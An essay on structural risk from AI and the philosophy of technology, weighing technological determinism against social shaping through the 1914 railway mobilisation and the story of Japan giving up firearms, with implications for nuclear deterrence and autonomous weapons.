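# AI as environment or tool: what structural AI risk owes to the philosophy of technology

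## Tool, environment and the question of determinism

Structural risk from artificial intelligence is the risk of harm that arises because AI changes the situation in which people make decisions, even if nobody misuses AI and no system malfunctions. The term belongs to AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle the technology, but the idea behind it is older. Since at least the nineteenth century, writers have disagreed about whether a technology is a tool that people use as they please or part of the surroundings that shape what they do, and about whether anyone can steer it.

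In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the website Lawfare, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts were sorting the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, and overlooking a good deal as a result. In misuse, a person uses a system for an unethical end, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories tend to focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, and so on remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for the culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a "structural perspective", which looks further back along the chain at the environment and incentives that made the last step likely.

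AI and the structure around it influence each other. Nuclear deterrence is an example of how AI can change the structure. It depends on each state keeping a second-strike capability, meaning enough surviving weapons to retaliate after a first attack. If AI made surveillance data much easier to collect and process, a state might be able to find missiles and submarines that its rival had thought safe. The rival would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. A war that began this way might involve no autonomous weapon and no AI error. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the scenario mainly as an illustration and said that its plausibility remained to be seen.

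Existing structures also affect how people build and use AI. After one of Uber's self-driving cars was in a fatal crash in early 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering whether to cut the unit. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system, but better vision software would not have relieved that pressure.

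### Structure, agency and a test

Social scientists describe this contrast as one between agency and structure. Agency is the capacity of a person or organisation to choose, and to have acted differently. Structure is whatever they find already in place and cannot change alone, such as rules, rivals, rewards and penalties. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse or accident looks for an agent who could have averted the harm by acting differently, such as an engineer who could have been more cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe started from the assumption that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk much the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may be more useful to study than the event that set off the slide.

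This gives a usable test, but the article assumes that it holds, which has to be shown in each case. That can be hard, as the Uber crash illustrates. If the engineers had left emergency braking on, the crash would probably not have happened, so in a narrow sense the conduct of one small group mattered a great deal. For the structural reading to be right, other engineers under the same pressures would have to have made a similar trade-off sooner or later, at Uber or elsewhere. That may well be true, but a single crash cannot establish it.

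Whittlestone and a co-author accept, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, that the crash was partly an accident involving some incompetence by the engineers. One reader of their post objected even to that, arguing that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. More generally, they argue that structure is a way of looking at any risk, and that accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. On this reading, it makes sense to ask how far a particular danger comes from incentives that push competent, well-meaning people towards harmful choices, but little sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural.

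### Three questions inside "tool or environment"

"Tool or environment" sounds like one choice, but it runs together three questions:

- Is technology neutral, so that its effects depend on the ends of its users?
- Do people control how it develops?
- Once a technology is in use, how strongly does it fix the social arrangements around it?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person could think that railways favour no particular purpose and that governments freely chose to build them, and still think the finished network left generals with very few options.

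In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003) distinguished four positions by whether they treat technology as neutral and whether they treat it as under human control.

| | People control its development | It develops by its own laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Instrumentalism | Determinism |
| **Technology carries values** | Critical theory | Substantivism |

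Instrumentalism is the common-sense view of technology. Feenberg illustrates it with the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. A gun is a means, and a bank robber and a police officer each use it for their own ends.

Determinists, in the table's sense, agree that technology is neutral but deny that people control it. They hold that inventors use a growing knowledge of nature to serve needs that all humans share, and that societies have to adapt to the results. Japan was something like a test of these two views. In the late nineteenth century, the Meiji government imported Western technology, believing it would serve Japanese values, but it soon seemed to undermine them. Whether it did is still disputed, because it is hard to say how distinctive Japanese society has remained.

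Substantivists hold that technology carries values of its own and that people do not control it. Feenberg explains the position by comparing money with religion. Money seems able to serve almost any way of life, whereas a religion commits its followers to a particular one. Substantivists think technology is more like religion, because a society that adopts it will end up devoted to efficiency and power, whatever its original aims. The best-known substantivist was the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that modern technology turns everything, including people, into raw material.

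Critical theory, Feenberg's own position, holds that technologies embody values but that people can change which ones through democratic pressure on design. In his example of guns, a society whose members carry them is a different place to live in from one whose members do not, and citizens can choose between the two by legislation. This choice concerns the framework of everyone's life, a higher level than any individual's decision about how to use a gun.

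The structural perspective does not fit clearly into any cell of this table. None of the mechanisms Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe requires AI to embody values, although their claim that AI can do harm by altering the environment in which people compete sounds like a denial of neutrality. A system that tracks submarines well would alarm a rival navy whatever values its designers held. On control, they argue that a single firm or state may be unable to resist the pressure it is under, but that several acting together might manage it. The article cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as occasions when nations did, at least for a while. The table's single column for "people control its development" does not distinguish what one actor can do from what many can do jointly, and most of the argument about structural risk depends on that distinction.

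### Hard and soft determinism

The table also leaves out how strong the determinism is. In *Introductory essay*, which opens a collection on the social shaping of technology, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) divide technological determinism into two theories. The first is that technical change follows from science or its own logic and reaches society from outside. They reject this theory of technology. The second is that technical change causes social change. They consider this theory of society partly true.

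That second theory comes in degrees, usually called hard and soft determinism, terms that go back to the historians Smith and Marx (1994) in *Does Technology Drive History?* Hard determinists think that once a technology is in place, its social consequences are inevitable, whatever people choose. Soft determinists think technology is one strong cause among several, and that its effects vary with the society that adopts it.

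The classic statement of the harder view is Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) defended part of this view, arguing that technical progress follows a single path on which no society can reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. But he limited the argument to capitalism, where the market operates without anyone directing it, and in a chapter for the 1994 collection he moved to a soft determinism in which technology and society act on each other.

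Historical evidence counts against hard technological determinism. The historian Lynn White attributed feudalism to the stirrup. Stirrups let a rider strike hard without falling off, but this kind of mounted combat was very expensive, and White argued that society reorganised itself to support a class of mounted warriors. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup may have had this effect among the Franks but did not in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. The effect also required other conditions, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable form of wealth. This is a good comparison because it holds the device fixed and varies the society. Richard Bulliet, in the 1994 collection, similarly reported that social barriers in Islamic countries kept block printing, the harnessing of horses and wheeled transport out of the mainstream.

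One possible answer to the English example is that the exception ended in 1066, when an army with mounted knights conquered the country. A single conquest is weak evidence, but it suggests a different kind of determinism, in which a society can decline a technology only as long as its rivals allow. Dafoe has defended a similar theory.

Part of the trouble is that critics and defenders often mean different things by the word. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, also writing in the 1994 collection, separated three senses:

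- **Norm-based.** Standards that belong to technical practice, such as efficiency and productivity, come loose from political and ethical values, and people judge by them alone.
- **Law-based, or "nomological".** Technology causes social practices, in the way that a law of nature would lead one to expect.
- **Unintended consequences.** People cannot foresee what their technologies will do.

Bimber thought that only the law-based sense was both technological and deterministic, and then only if "technology" means artifacts alone. If the word also covers ways of organising production, society is already part of the supposed cause. Few, if any, historians of technology hold the law-based view. The 2019 article describes harms that nobody wanted or intended, so it seems closest to the unintended-consequences sense, which Bimber did not count as determinism. However, an incentive so strong that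 nearly everyone gives in to it would work much like a law, and only evidence can show whether such incentives exist.

### Social constructivism and the bicycle

Social constructivists object to determinism by asking how a technology came to have its form. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, took their method from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. The belief in X-rays, which exist, needs the same sort of explanation as the belief in N-rays, which do not. Applied to machines, this rule means that a historian may not explain a design's success simply by saying that it was the best one.

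Three concepts are central. A relevant social group is a set of people who attach the same meaning to an artifact. Interpretative flexibility means that different groups attach different meanings to the same artifact. Closure is the process by which the disagreement ends and one design comes to seem obvious.

The standard example is the bicycle. The leading design in the 1870s was the high-wheeled Ordinary. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling among the relevant groups. *The Social Construction*, an outline of the case, describes the early riders as mostly well-off young men who wanted sport and speed. Women found the Ordinary unstable, and dress codes and moral disapproval had confined them to tricycles. In Rosen's account, *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the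 modern "safety" bicycle took nineteen years to settle into its familiar form of low wheels, rear chain drive, diamond frame and air tyres. The groups that mattered most to the outcome were women, elderly men and racing cyclists. Low wheels and air tyres addressed women's and elderly men's worries about safety.

Constructivists conclude from cases like the bicycle that technical considerations leave room for several workable designs, so whichever design wins, "it could have been different", as Klein and Kleinman summarize the view in *The Social Construction of Technology*. The bicycle does show that the demands of particular users shaped a design that now looks like plain technical progress. It is weaker evidence that things could have turned out otherwise, because a machine that satisfied women, elderly men and racers alike may just have been better for most purposes.

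The approach, which Klein and Kleinman call agency-centred, conflicts less with a structural perspective than that label suggests. The agents in the bicycle story are groups of people acting over nineteen years, whereas the structural test concerns one decision-maker in a situation that is already fixed, perhaps with hours to act. Both accounts can therefore be right about the same technology at different times. The constructivist account is then stronger while the design is still open, and the structural perspective is more useful once rivals have built their plans around it.

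The dispute has practical consequences, because people who believe that technology simply arrives will think about how to adapt to it, not how to shape it. This was MacKenzie and Wajcman's main complaint against determinism. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds the same attitude in public talk about AI. Its main example is an October 2025 video in which US senator Bernie Sanders treats AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. Most academic specialists, however, favour some form of social shaping.

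Leo Marx, quoted in The New Atlantis, objects to saying that a cotton-picking machine "transformed" the economy of the American South, because this draws attention away from the economic and political relations that drove black farm workers north. The same objection applies when writers on structural risk say that AI undermines deterrence without mentioning the governments that would order and pay for the tracking of submarines. The Uber example is less open to this objection because it includes the people involved and the pressures on them.

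Ten cases follow, most of them historical and the last from July 2026. Each covers the theory's claim, whether the history supports it, and the implications for AI. The railways of 1914 come first because Zwetsloot and Dafoe used them as their own example, though they grant that scholars still debate the railways' role in the war.

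## Railway timetables in July 1914

The continental powers trained conscripts for two or three years and then sent them home as reservists. Most of the soldiers who fought in August 1914 were reservists whom their governments had to call up, equip and carry to a frontier by train. Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw on an interpretation in which this system helped cause the war. On this view, interlocking train schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and a crisis in which many leaders thought they were defending themselves became a general war.

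### How armies mobilised by rail

Mobilisation came in two stages. Reservists, horses and stores first travelled to their regiments' depots. In the second stage, which soldiers called concentration, complete units went by train to a deployment zone near the frontier, from which they marched. In *War by train timetable*, the popular historian Paul Ham says Germany used 20,800 trains to carry about two million men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tonnes of supplies.

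A double-track line could take about 60 trains a day by 1914, up from 12 in the war of 1870, according to figures that Bruno Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. Thousands of trains still had to share the lines, so staff officers gave each one a slot. An officer's article of 1935, which Raúl M reproduced on a military history forum, says the German tables showed which units travelled on which train, when and where they boarded and got off, and where the animals stopped for water. In peacetime, the staff printed the tables for the first four days and kept them secret.

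A late train could delay those behind it, and a rerouted train might leave its wagons far from the troops who needed them next. Russian generals therefore objected to partial mobilisation in July 1914. If Russia called up only the districts facing Austria-Hungary and later needed the rest, its men and wagons would be in the wrong places for the full plan. But Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's war, notes that until a certain point planners could stop or reroute transports without losing much time.

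Speed mattered most to Germany, which expected to fight France and Russia together. Its plan, usually named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, sent most of the army through Belgium into France while a smaller force held off the Russians. Sass notes in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* that the plan allowed six weeks to defeat France. It assumed that Russia would mobilise slowly, so every day that Russia prepared while Germany waited shortened the time available. The army also had to take the Belgian fortress of Liège quickly to clear its route. German mobilisation led almost directly to an attack, whereas other powers could mobilise and then wait behind their frontiers.

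### From the ultimatum to 1 August

Governments made several of the most important decisions before any of these trains moved. After a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June, ministers in Vienna decided to provoke a war with Serbia. Germany promised its support on 5 July, even if this led to a European war. According to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, the ministers then wrote an ultimatum that they meant Serbia to refuse. They delivered it on 23 July with a 48-hour deadline.

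On 24 and 25 July, the Russian government decided to stand by Serbia even if it meant war, and began secret preparations that would let it mobilise faster. German intelligence noticed these preparations. On 28 July, the day Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, warned his government that Germany's military position was getting worse from day to day.

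The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought Russia was bluffing until 29 July, when he learned that it had ordered partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. The same day, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war, but offered to obtain satisfaction for Austria-Hungary through mediation. At three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann told Vienna to accept a negotiated solution. That afternoon, the Tsar agreed to general mobilisation.

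On 31 July Grey went further and was prepared to tell France and Russia that Britain would not fight on their side if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. By then Berlin knew that Russia had ordered mobilisation. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and on 1 August it mobilised and declared war on Russia. France mobilised the same day.

That afternoon, the Kaiser tried to change the plan. His ambassador in London had mistakenly reported that Britain might keep the French out of the war if Germany did not attack them. Wilhelm told Moltke to send the whole army east. By his own later account, Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that trying would produce an armed crowd without supplies. They agreed to continue the western deployment but hold back the advance into Luxembourg. A telegram from London that night showed that there was no such offer,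 and the advance went ahead.

Moltke may have been wrong about the trains. Barbara Tuchman, in *The Guns of August* (1962), reports that Hermann von Staab, a general from the army's railway section, took the remark as an insult to his department and wrote a book to refute it. Staab calculated that, if given notice on 1 August, he could have had four of Germany's seven armies in the east by 15 August. His calculation was only on paper, and he was defending his profession, so it is not proof. But the General Staff had kept an alternative plan for deploying in the east until 1913, when it decided it did not need one and stopped updating it, so the Kaiser had no eastern plan to order in 1914.

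### Taylor's thesis and Trachtenberg's reply

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made the strongest claim for the railways, that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". He argued that armies of millions could move only by rail, that staffs could not improvise the timetables, and that the wagons, once started, had to keep rolling to their destinations. No government could pause to negotiate without falling behind its enemies. Tuchman gave a similar account, in which heads of state tried to back away from war but were forced on by military schedules.

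Marc Trachtenberg doubts that leaders lost control in this way. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum with Jervis and other colleagues, he argues that governments understood the risks they were taking. The Russians tried to hide their preparations, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought them harmless. They knew that the German plan depended on moving first, and they hoped to get as far as they could before Germany reacted. The head of the Russian army's mobilisation section later wrote that after the decisions of 24 July, war was already a settled matter. Trachtenberg thinks this is probably too extreme, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the war was an accident of scheduling.

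He accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have succeeded, and calls this part of the argument powerful and largely correct. But he objects that the negotiations existed only because of the military measures. Bethmann had shown little interest in a settlement until Russian mobilisation convinced him that the danger was real. The measures made governments willing to bargain while leaving them less time to do it, so it is misleading to picture diplomats making steady progress until generals interrupted them.

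Two other contributors to the forum think Trachtenberg is too kind to Germany. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a local one because they wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If that is right, the order in which the armies mobilised hardly matters. Stephen Schuker reaches a similar conclusion. Bethmann's telegram of 30 July is hard for them to explain, since a chancellor who wanted a continental war had little reason to press Vienna to settle. But he sent it very late, after Germany had spent weeks encouraging Austria-Hungary to act.

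### The railways that Russia had not yet built

Timetables were only one way in which railways affected the crisis. David Stevenson's work directs attention to the years before it, when governments competed to move troops faster. European track almost tripled between 1870 and 1914, from 105,000 to 290,000 kilometres. Ham, who draws on Stevenson, counts the lines that each side could use to reach the Franco-German border:

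| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 9 | 4 |
| 1886 | 9 | 12 |
| 1913 | 13 | 16 |

Russia worried the Germans more. Only 27 per cent of its lines had double track in 1914, compared with 38 per cent in Germany. In December 1913, France and Russia agreed on a railway-building programme, and Ham reports that a French loan was to pay for 5,330 kilometres of strategic line within four years. In *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, Stevenson (2016) estimates that by 1917–18 the programme would have let Russia carry its mobilised divisions to the deployment zone up to 30 per cent faster. The German plan depended on Russia being slow, so faster deployment would have undermined it.

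By this account, railways that Russia had not yet built gave German leaders a reason to fight in 1914. Stevenson thinks an arms race becomes dangerous when one side is declining and the other is rising, and he finds the same pattern before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. But he does not treat technology as the independent cause. Railways were not new by 1913, and Russia's programme was a political decision that French money made possible. He concludes that the arms race was necessary for the war but far from sufficient to explain it.

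His comparisons with earlier periods also count against Taylor. France and Germany went through an arms race between 1887 and 1893 without going to war, and by then French railways may have matched or surpassed German ones in capacity. During the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, Russia held a trial mobilisation and kept an extra 350,000 conscripts in the ranks. By early 1913, Europe had almost three quarters of a million more men under arms than was normal in peacetime, and the great powers still avoided fighting one another.

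### Did the railways cause the war?

These earlier crises make it hard to believe that railways made war inevitable. The powers already had mass armies and railway timetables, yet governments had repeatedly avoided war. Trachtenberg thinks that even in the last days of July 1914, the crisis could easily have ended differently.

There is a stronger case that leaders chose war and that their plans served the choice. The historian Herwig, summarising a collection he edited with Richard Hamilton, reports that a group of perhaps five to ten people took the decision in each country. The view fits Vienna well, where ministers set out to start a war with Serbia, but it fits Berlin less well. Jarausch (1969), in *The illusion of limited war*, describes Bethmann's policy as a "calculated risk" in which he backed a local war in the hope of splitting France and Britain from Russia, accepting that it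 might become a continental one. The gamble failed partly because Russia ordered general mobilisation.

Bethmann chose to take a calculated risk, and the railways worsened his odds by shortening the time for second thoughts. They also gave him a reason to act sooner, since Russia's new lines would soon weaken Germany's position. The evidence therefore best supports the conclusion that railways made war more likely, though nobody can say by how much. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, reaches a similar view of the longer rivalry between France and Germany, arguing that railways may not have led directly to war but did quicken the competition.

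Even this effect depended on what people believed about railways. Van Evera (1984) argues that railways, along with machine guns and barbed wire, increasingly helped defenders, while Europeans became more convinced that attackers would win quickly. If he is right, much of the pressure to move first came from a mistake about the technology. An army that had the same trains but planned to defend its frontiers would have had less reason to hurry.

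About the railways, Zwetsloot and Dafoe need only the claim about probability. They call the railways a contributing factor and write that "the importance of railroads as a cause of WWI continues to be debated". But their argument also relies on the more contentious claim that the war came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. If Copeland is right that Germany wanted a continental war, then 1914 looks more like a case of misuse, in which an aggressor used the railways for the purpose its planners intended.

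Their test is whether one person could have lowered the risk by acting differently, and the result depends on the date. On 1 August 1914, even the Kaiser could not turn the army east, at least not with the plans he had. In 1913, a few officers could have kept the eastern plan up to date, and in early July 1914, a German refusal to back Vienna might have stopped it. Leaders were under real pressure at the end of the crisis, but a fairly small number of identifiable people had created that pressure.

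### AI and the fear of a first strike

The AI counterpart to this case is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario in which AI exposes a state's nuclear forces to a first strike. In a crisis, that state's government would be in something like Moltke's position on 28 July, watching its ability to fight shrink as it waited.

The technical bar for gaining an advantage by moving first is much higher than it was in 1914. A few days' lead in mobilizing by rail could help a country even if the enemy army survived. A nuclear attacker has to find nearly all of its rival's weapons, because one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. AI that found most of the rival's submarines would still leave the attacker open to terrible retaliation.

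The history of 1914 suggests that fear could do damage well before AI can track submarines. Germany reacted to railways planned for 1917, and on Van Evera's account every army overrated the advantage of attacking. A nuclear state might likewise react to a forecast of what its rival's AI will do, or to an exaggerated report of what it can do already. A government that feared a first strike would have reason to put its missiles on higher alert, or to let commanders launch without waiting for orders from the capital, but either step would alarm the rival. How plausible the scenario is therefore depends on what governments believe about AI as well as on what the systems can do.

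Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar pressure in cyber operations, where many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders. States already have reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins, and a stronger offence would give them more. They also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A government that hands decisions to machines for this reason will have even less time to reconsider than Bethmann had. It can preserve some of that time through planning, for example by basing weapons where they could survive an attack and by maintaining an option to wait, as Germany did until 1913.

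## Japan's firearms and the American warships of 1853

In July 1914, governments had days to respond to a rival's use of the railways, but competition can also act on a society over generations. Dafoe built a theory on this in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), four years before the Lawfare article on structural risk. He defended a position that most scholars of technology rejected. His main historical case was Japan, which, according to a well-known account, gave up firearms for two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853.

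Dafoe began by examining how scholars used the term "technological determinism". He took the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest for it in each of three leading journals, and concluded that scholars mostly used it to dismiss other people's views. In a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he recalled hearing in his doctoral department at Cornell that nobody serious held the position. The 60 references are a small sample from one field, so they show at most that the label was unpopular there, and they are little evidence on whether the claims behind it are false.

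Dafoe went beyond the split between hard and soft determinism and proposed a continuum from constructivism to technology that follows its own course. He counted even fairly mild claims as determinist, such as Winner's claim that designers can build political aims into an artifact.

### Close-up studies and long-run patterns

Scholars' positions on the continuum depend partly on how closely they look, a point Dafoe took from the historian Thomas Misa. Someone who follows a few engineers through a project sees them disagree, guess and change their minds, while someone who compares societies over thousands of years sees regularities that no single decision explains. Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours several examples of such regularities, including faster transport, taller buildings, and the archaeologists' observation that deeper layers hold the remains of simpler societies. He also mentioned farming,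 which spread widely even though it seems to have left the typical person less healthy until the Industrial Revolution. Its spread would be hard to explain if history were just the sum of what people were trying to achieve.

Dafoe compared the dispute to an imaginary science of waves. Some researchers study how wind ruffles the water, and others throw in stones. Another researcher notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead, everywhere in the world. The others would be wrong to dismiss this pattern just because they could not see the moon pulling on anything. But the researcher would still need to explain it, and Dafoe accepted that determinists also needed to explain the patterns they claimed.

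### Competition and the open door

Lynn White, whose stirrup thesis made him a standard example of a determinist, also wrote the line that critics of determinism like to quote, that a new device "merely opens a door". People may walk through or stay where they are. Dafoe's reply was that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He called the theory military-economic adaptationism, and it needs three conditions:

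- A new technology, or a new way of organising people around it, gives its users a military or economic advantage.
- At least one group takes it up.
- Competition is strong enough that other groups must copy the first one or lose resources to it.

When all three conditions hold, most people's preferences make little difference. A society may dislike the new way of living and even vote against it, but competition with neighbours who have adopted it will eventually force the change. The theory therefore places determinism in the relations between groups, and doesn't assume that machines have a will of their own. It also implies that competition determines some technologies more than others. Over a century, it should leave little choice about weapons or steel, but much more about the design of a garden gate.

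Dafoe presents this as a special case of a wider theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which various pressures select among the ways of living that people try. Constructivist accounts are also special cases. In the history of the bicycle, for instance, the selection came from riders' demands rather than military pressure. The wider theory accommodates both accounts, but it leaves open how often war and trade override other pressures. An evolutionary theory does not by itself predict a single path, because selection can only work on the variants that people happen to produce, and several of them may be good enough to survive.

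White's thesis would illustrate the mechanism well if the English lost in 1066 because they had not taken up mounted combat. But the medieval historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked White for relying on "scanty evidence about the progress of technology" (quoted in *Technological determinism*), and pointed to the view that English and Norman methods of fighting did not differ much in the eleventh century. If that view is right, the Norman Conquest cannot show what happens to a society that declines a better way of fighting.

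### Vicarious selection

An obvious objection to the theory is that wars are rare. Most engineers, managers and ministers never have to make a decision because an enemy army forces them to. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, asked whether anyone really believed that Britain chose its housing policy for fear of a French or Russian invasion.

Dafoe's answer relies on vicarious selection, a term he took from a historian of aircraft design. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel, which imitates the conditions of flight, so they can reject bad designs without the expense of building and crashing real aeroplanes. Governments and firms do something similar when they consider how a rival would exploit a weakness, then change course before the rival acts, so competition can shape a society for decades without any fighting.

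This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a government builds up its industry during a long peace, Dafoe can say that it anticipated a threat, while a critic can say that its members believed in capitalism or national greatness. Dafoe concedes that the evidence may fit either explanation. He needed a society that had not already adapted to the pressure, so that its effect would be visible when it came.

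### Perry's arrival

Dafoe thought Tokugawa Japan was such a society. The Tokugawa shoguns were military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867, with the samurai, or warriors, at the top of a strict social order. Japan already had firearms and cannon when they came to power. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until nobody remembered how. Japan also largely avoided contact with the outside world for roughly two hundred years.

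In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with orders to open Japan to trade. His steamships could move against the wind without sails. In Dafoe's telling, he showed what his guns could do to the shore and promised to return with more ships in a year for an answer. For about fifteen years, rival groups fought over how to respond. The upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which placed the emperor at the head of a government determined to modernise. The new government sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry, and by the Second World War Japan could fight Britain and the United States for control of Asia.

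Dafoe found the case unusually clear. Countries often copy a powerful neighbour partly because they admire it, which makes the effect of force hard to isolate. Japan had made its own choices about firearms and industry, and it changed direction after American warships appeared off its coast. It had been free to make those choices only as long as the Western powers left it alone. Wiblin added that this freedom depended on the sea, since a state on the Asian steppe would have had to worry about invasion all along. Dafoe interprets the late arrival of Britain's national electricity grid in much the same way.

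### What historians say about the guns

The story of the lost guns became famous through *Giving Up the Gun*, a short 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. According to a summary in Kirkus Reviews at the time, the gun had beaten the sword by 1575, and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of European ones. After 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two centuries. Perrin took this as proof that a society can give up a weapon it has already adopted. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a historian's review for the Dartmouth alumni magazine, praised the story but questioned its lessons. Watt could not see how it proved that a civilised society can prosper without economic growth.

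Historians of Japan have since disputed the story itself. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, an article on myths about Japanese gun control, sets out their findings, relying mainly on Hisashi Fujiki and Kouichi Takei. Perrin's claim that Japan became almost entirely free of guns is very hard to reconcile with the records that local lords kept of guns in the villages:

| Area | Year | Guns held by villagers |
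|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain, major parts | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Kumamoto domain, major parts | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | more than 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436, among 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 |

In Matsumoto the warriors had only 200 guns, a fifth as many as the villagers, who used theirs to hunt and to keep boar, deer and monkeys off the crops. The lord of Mibu had to keep 80 guns ready for the shogunate in case of war, which suggests that guns had not become dishonourable weapons that no samurai would touch.

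The events around 1637 are especially hard to reconcile with Perrin's account, in which Japan was abandoning the gun at just this time. In that year about 14,000 villagers rose against their lords in the domains of Shimabara and Karatsu, and both sides used firearms. After the government crushed the revolt, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his lands, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

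Perrin's followers often trace the policy to a 1588 order by the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi that villagers hand over their weapons. The order mentioned firearms, but Enomoto argues that in practice it mainly regulated who could carry swords. A pair of swords marked a man as a warrior, and the authorities wanted that distinction to be visible. They made much less effort to take guns from farmers.

The Tokugawa did restrict the use of guns against people. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to destroy any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also seem to have had an informal understanding that they would not shoot at each other. Villagers sometimes took guns to protests, but they fired them as signals. Each village decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one man lost his because his neighbours thought he was selfish.

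Enomoto writes that another historian, Howell, has refuted Perrin in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009). The historian Thomas Conlan remarks that Perrin's book gives prominence to accounts of how the gun first came to Japan, including a Portuguese traveller's colourful memoir. Perrin could learn little from such sources about what happened to guns a century later.

### Does the example survive?

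Dafoe's statement that Japan "lost the technology" looks wrong as stated. Village records show people repairing and replacing guns, which would have been difficult if nobody could make them. *not giving up the gun*, a discussion on a collectors' forum, says that lists of gunsmiths contain thousands of names and that many worked throughout the period. One contributor suggests that the shogunate gave up only the attempt to develop better guns. Collectors are not the best authority on this, but the suggestion would explain how Japan could have so many guns and still be unable to counter Perry's warships.

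A weaker version of the case holds up. Japan kept most foreigners out and fell far behind in ships and heavy guns. A theory of competition can easily explain this. The shogunate had stopped the domains from fighting one another, and the sea kept other enemies away, so nobody had much need for a better musket until a stronger power arrived.

But this version is less useful to Dafoe as a test. He wanted to see whether competition would override a community's deliberate rejection of a useful technology. The Tokugawa rejected foreign contact, and military stagnation may have been largely a by-product. Their control over the use of guns also began to weaken before Perry came. Enomoto reports that the growth of a commercial economy in the nineteenth century produced more landless people, some of whom became outlaws with illegal guns. The old order was therefore already under internal strain, and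 the American ships were not the only cause of its fall.

The theory also explains only part of the Meiji reforms. According to the theory, a society under pressure will either adapt or lose out, and some societies did lose out to the Western powers. That pressure explains why Japan could not go on as before, but not why the reformers restored an emperor. The reasons Japan adapted so well lie in its politics, where fifteen years of conflict suggest that how to adapt was not obvious to the people involved.

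Japan's strict gun laws date from the American-led occupation after 1945. The occupiers ordered the government to collect weapons from civilians, and by March 1946 the authorities had taken nearly 400,000 rifles and about as many hunting guns. An ordinance that June banned most private ownership, and later laws have kept the general prohibition in force. Superior military power again changed what Japan did with guns, but this time the victor imposed a rule that it did not follow at home. A country that wins a war can spread both its own arrangements and its preferences for other people, whether or not either helped it win.

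Dafoe knew his theory could be overapplied, and he warned against "just so" stories, in which a scholar sees that some practice survived and then invents an advantage to explain it. He thought that regulated markets were among the least deterministic settings, and that military competition had weakened. Ten years later he told 80,000 Hours that it had declined a lot, though a claim that a country was falling behind an adversary could still influence its domestic politics. Given these limits, the theory applies best over long periods and to useful technologies, where rivals can seriously harm each other and no authority stands above them.

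### Technologies that societies did without

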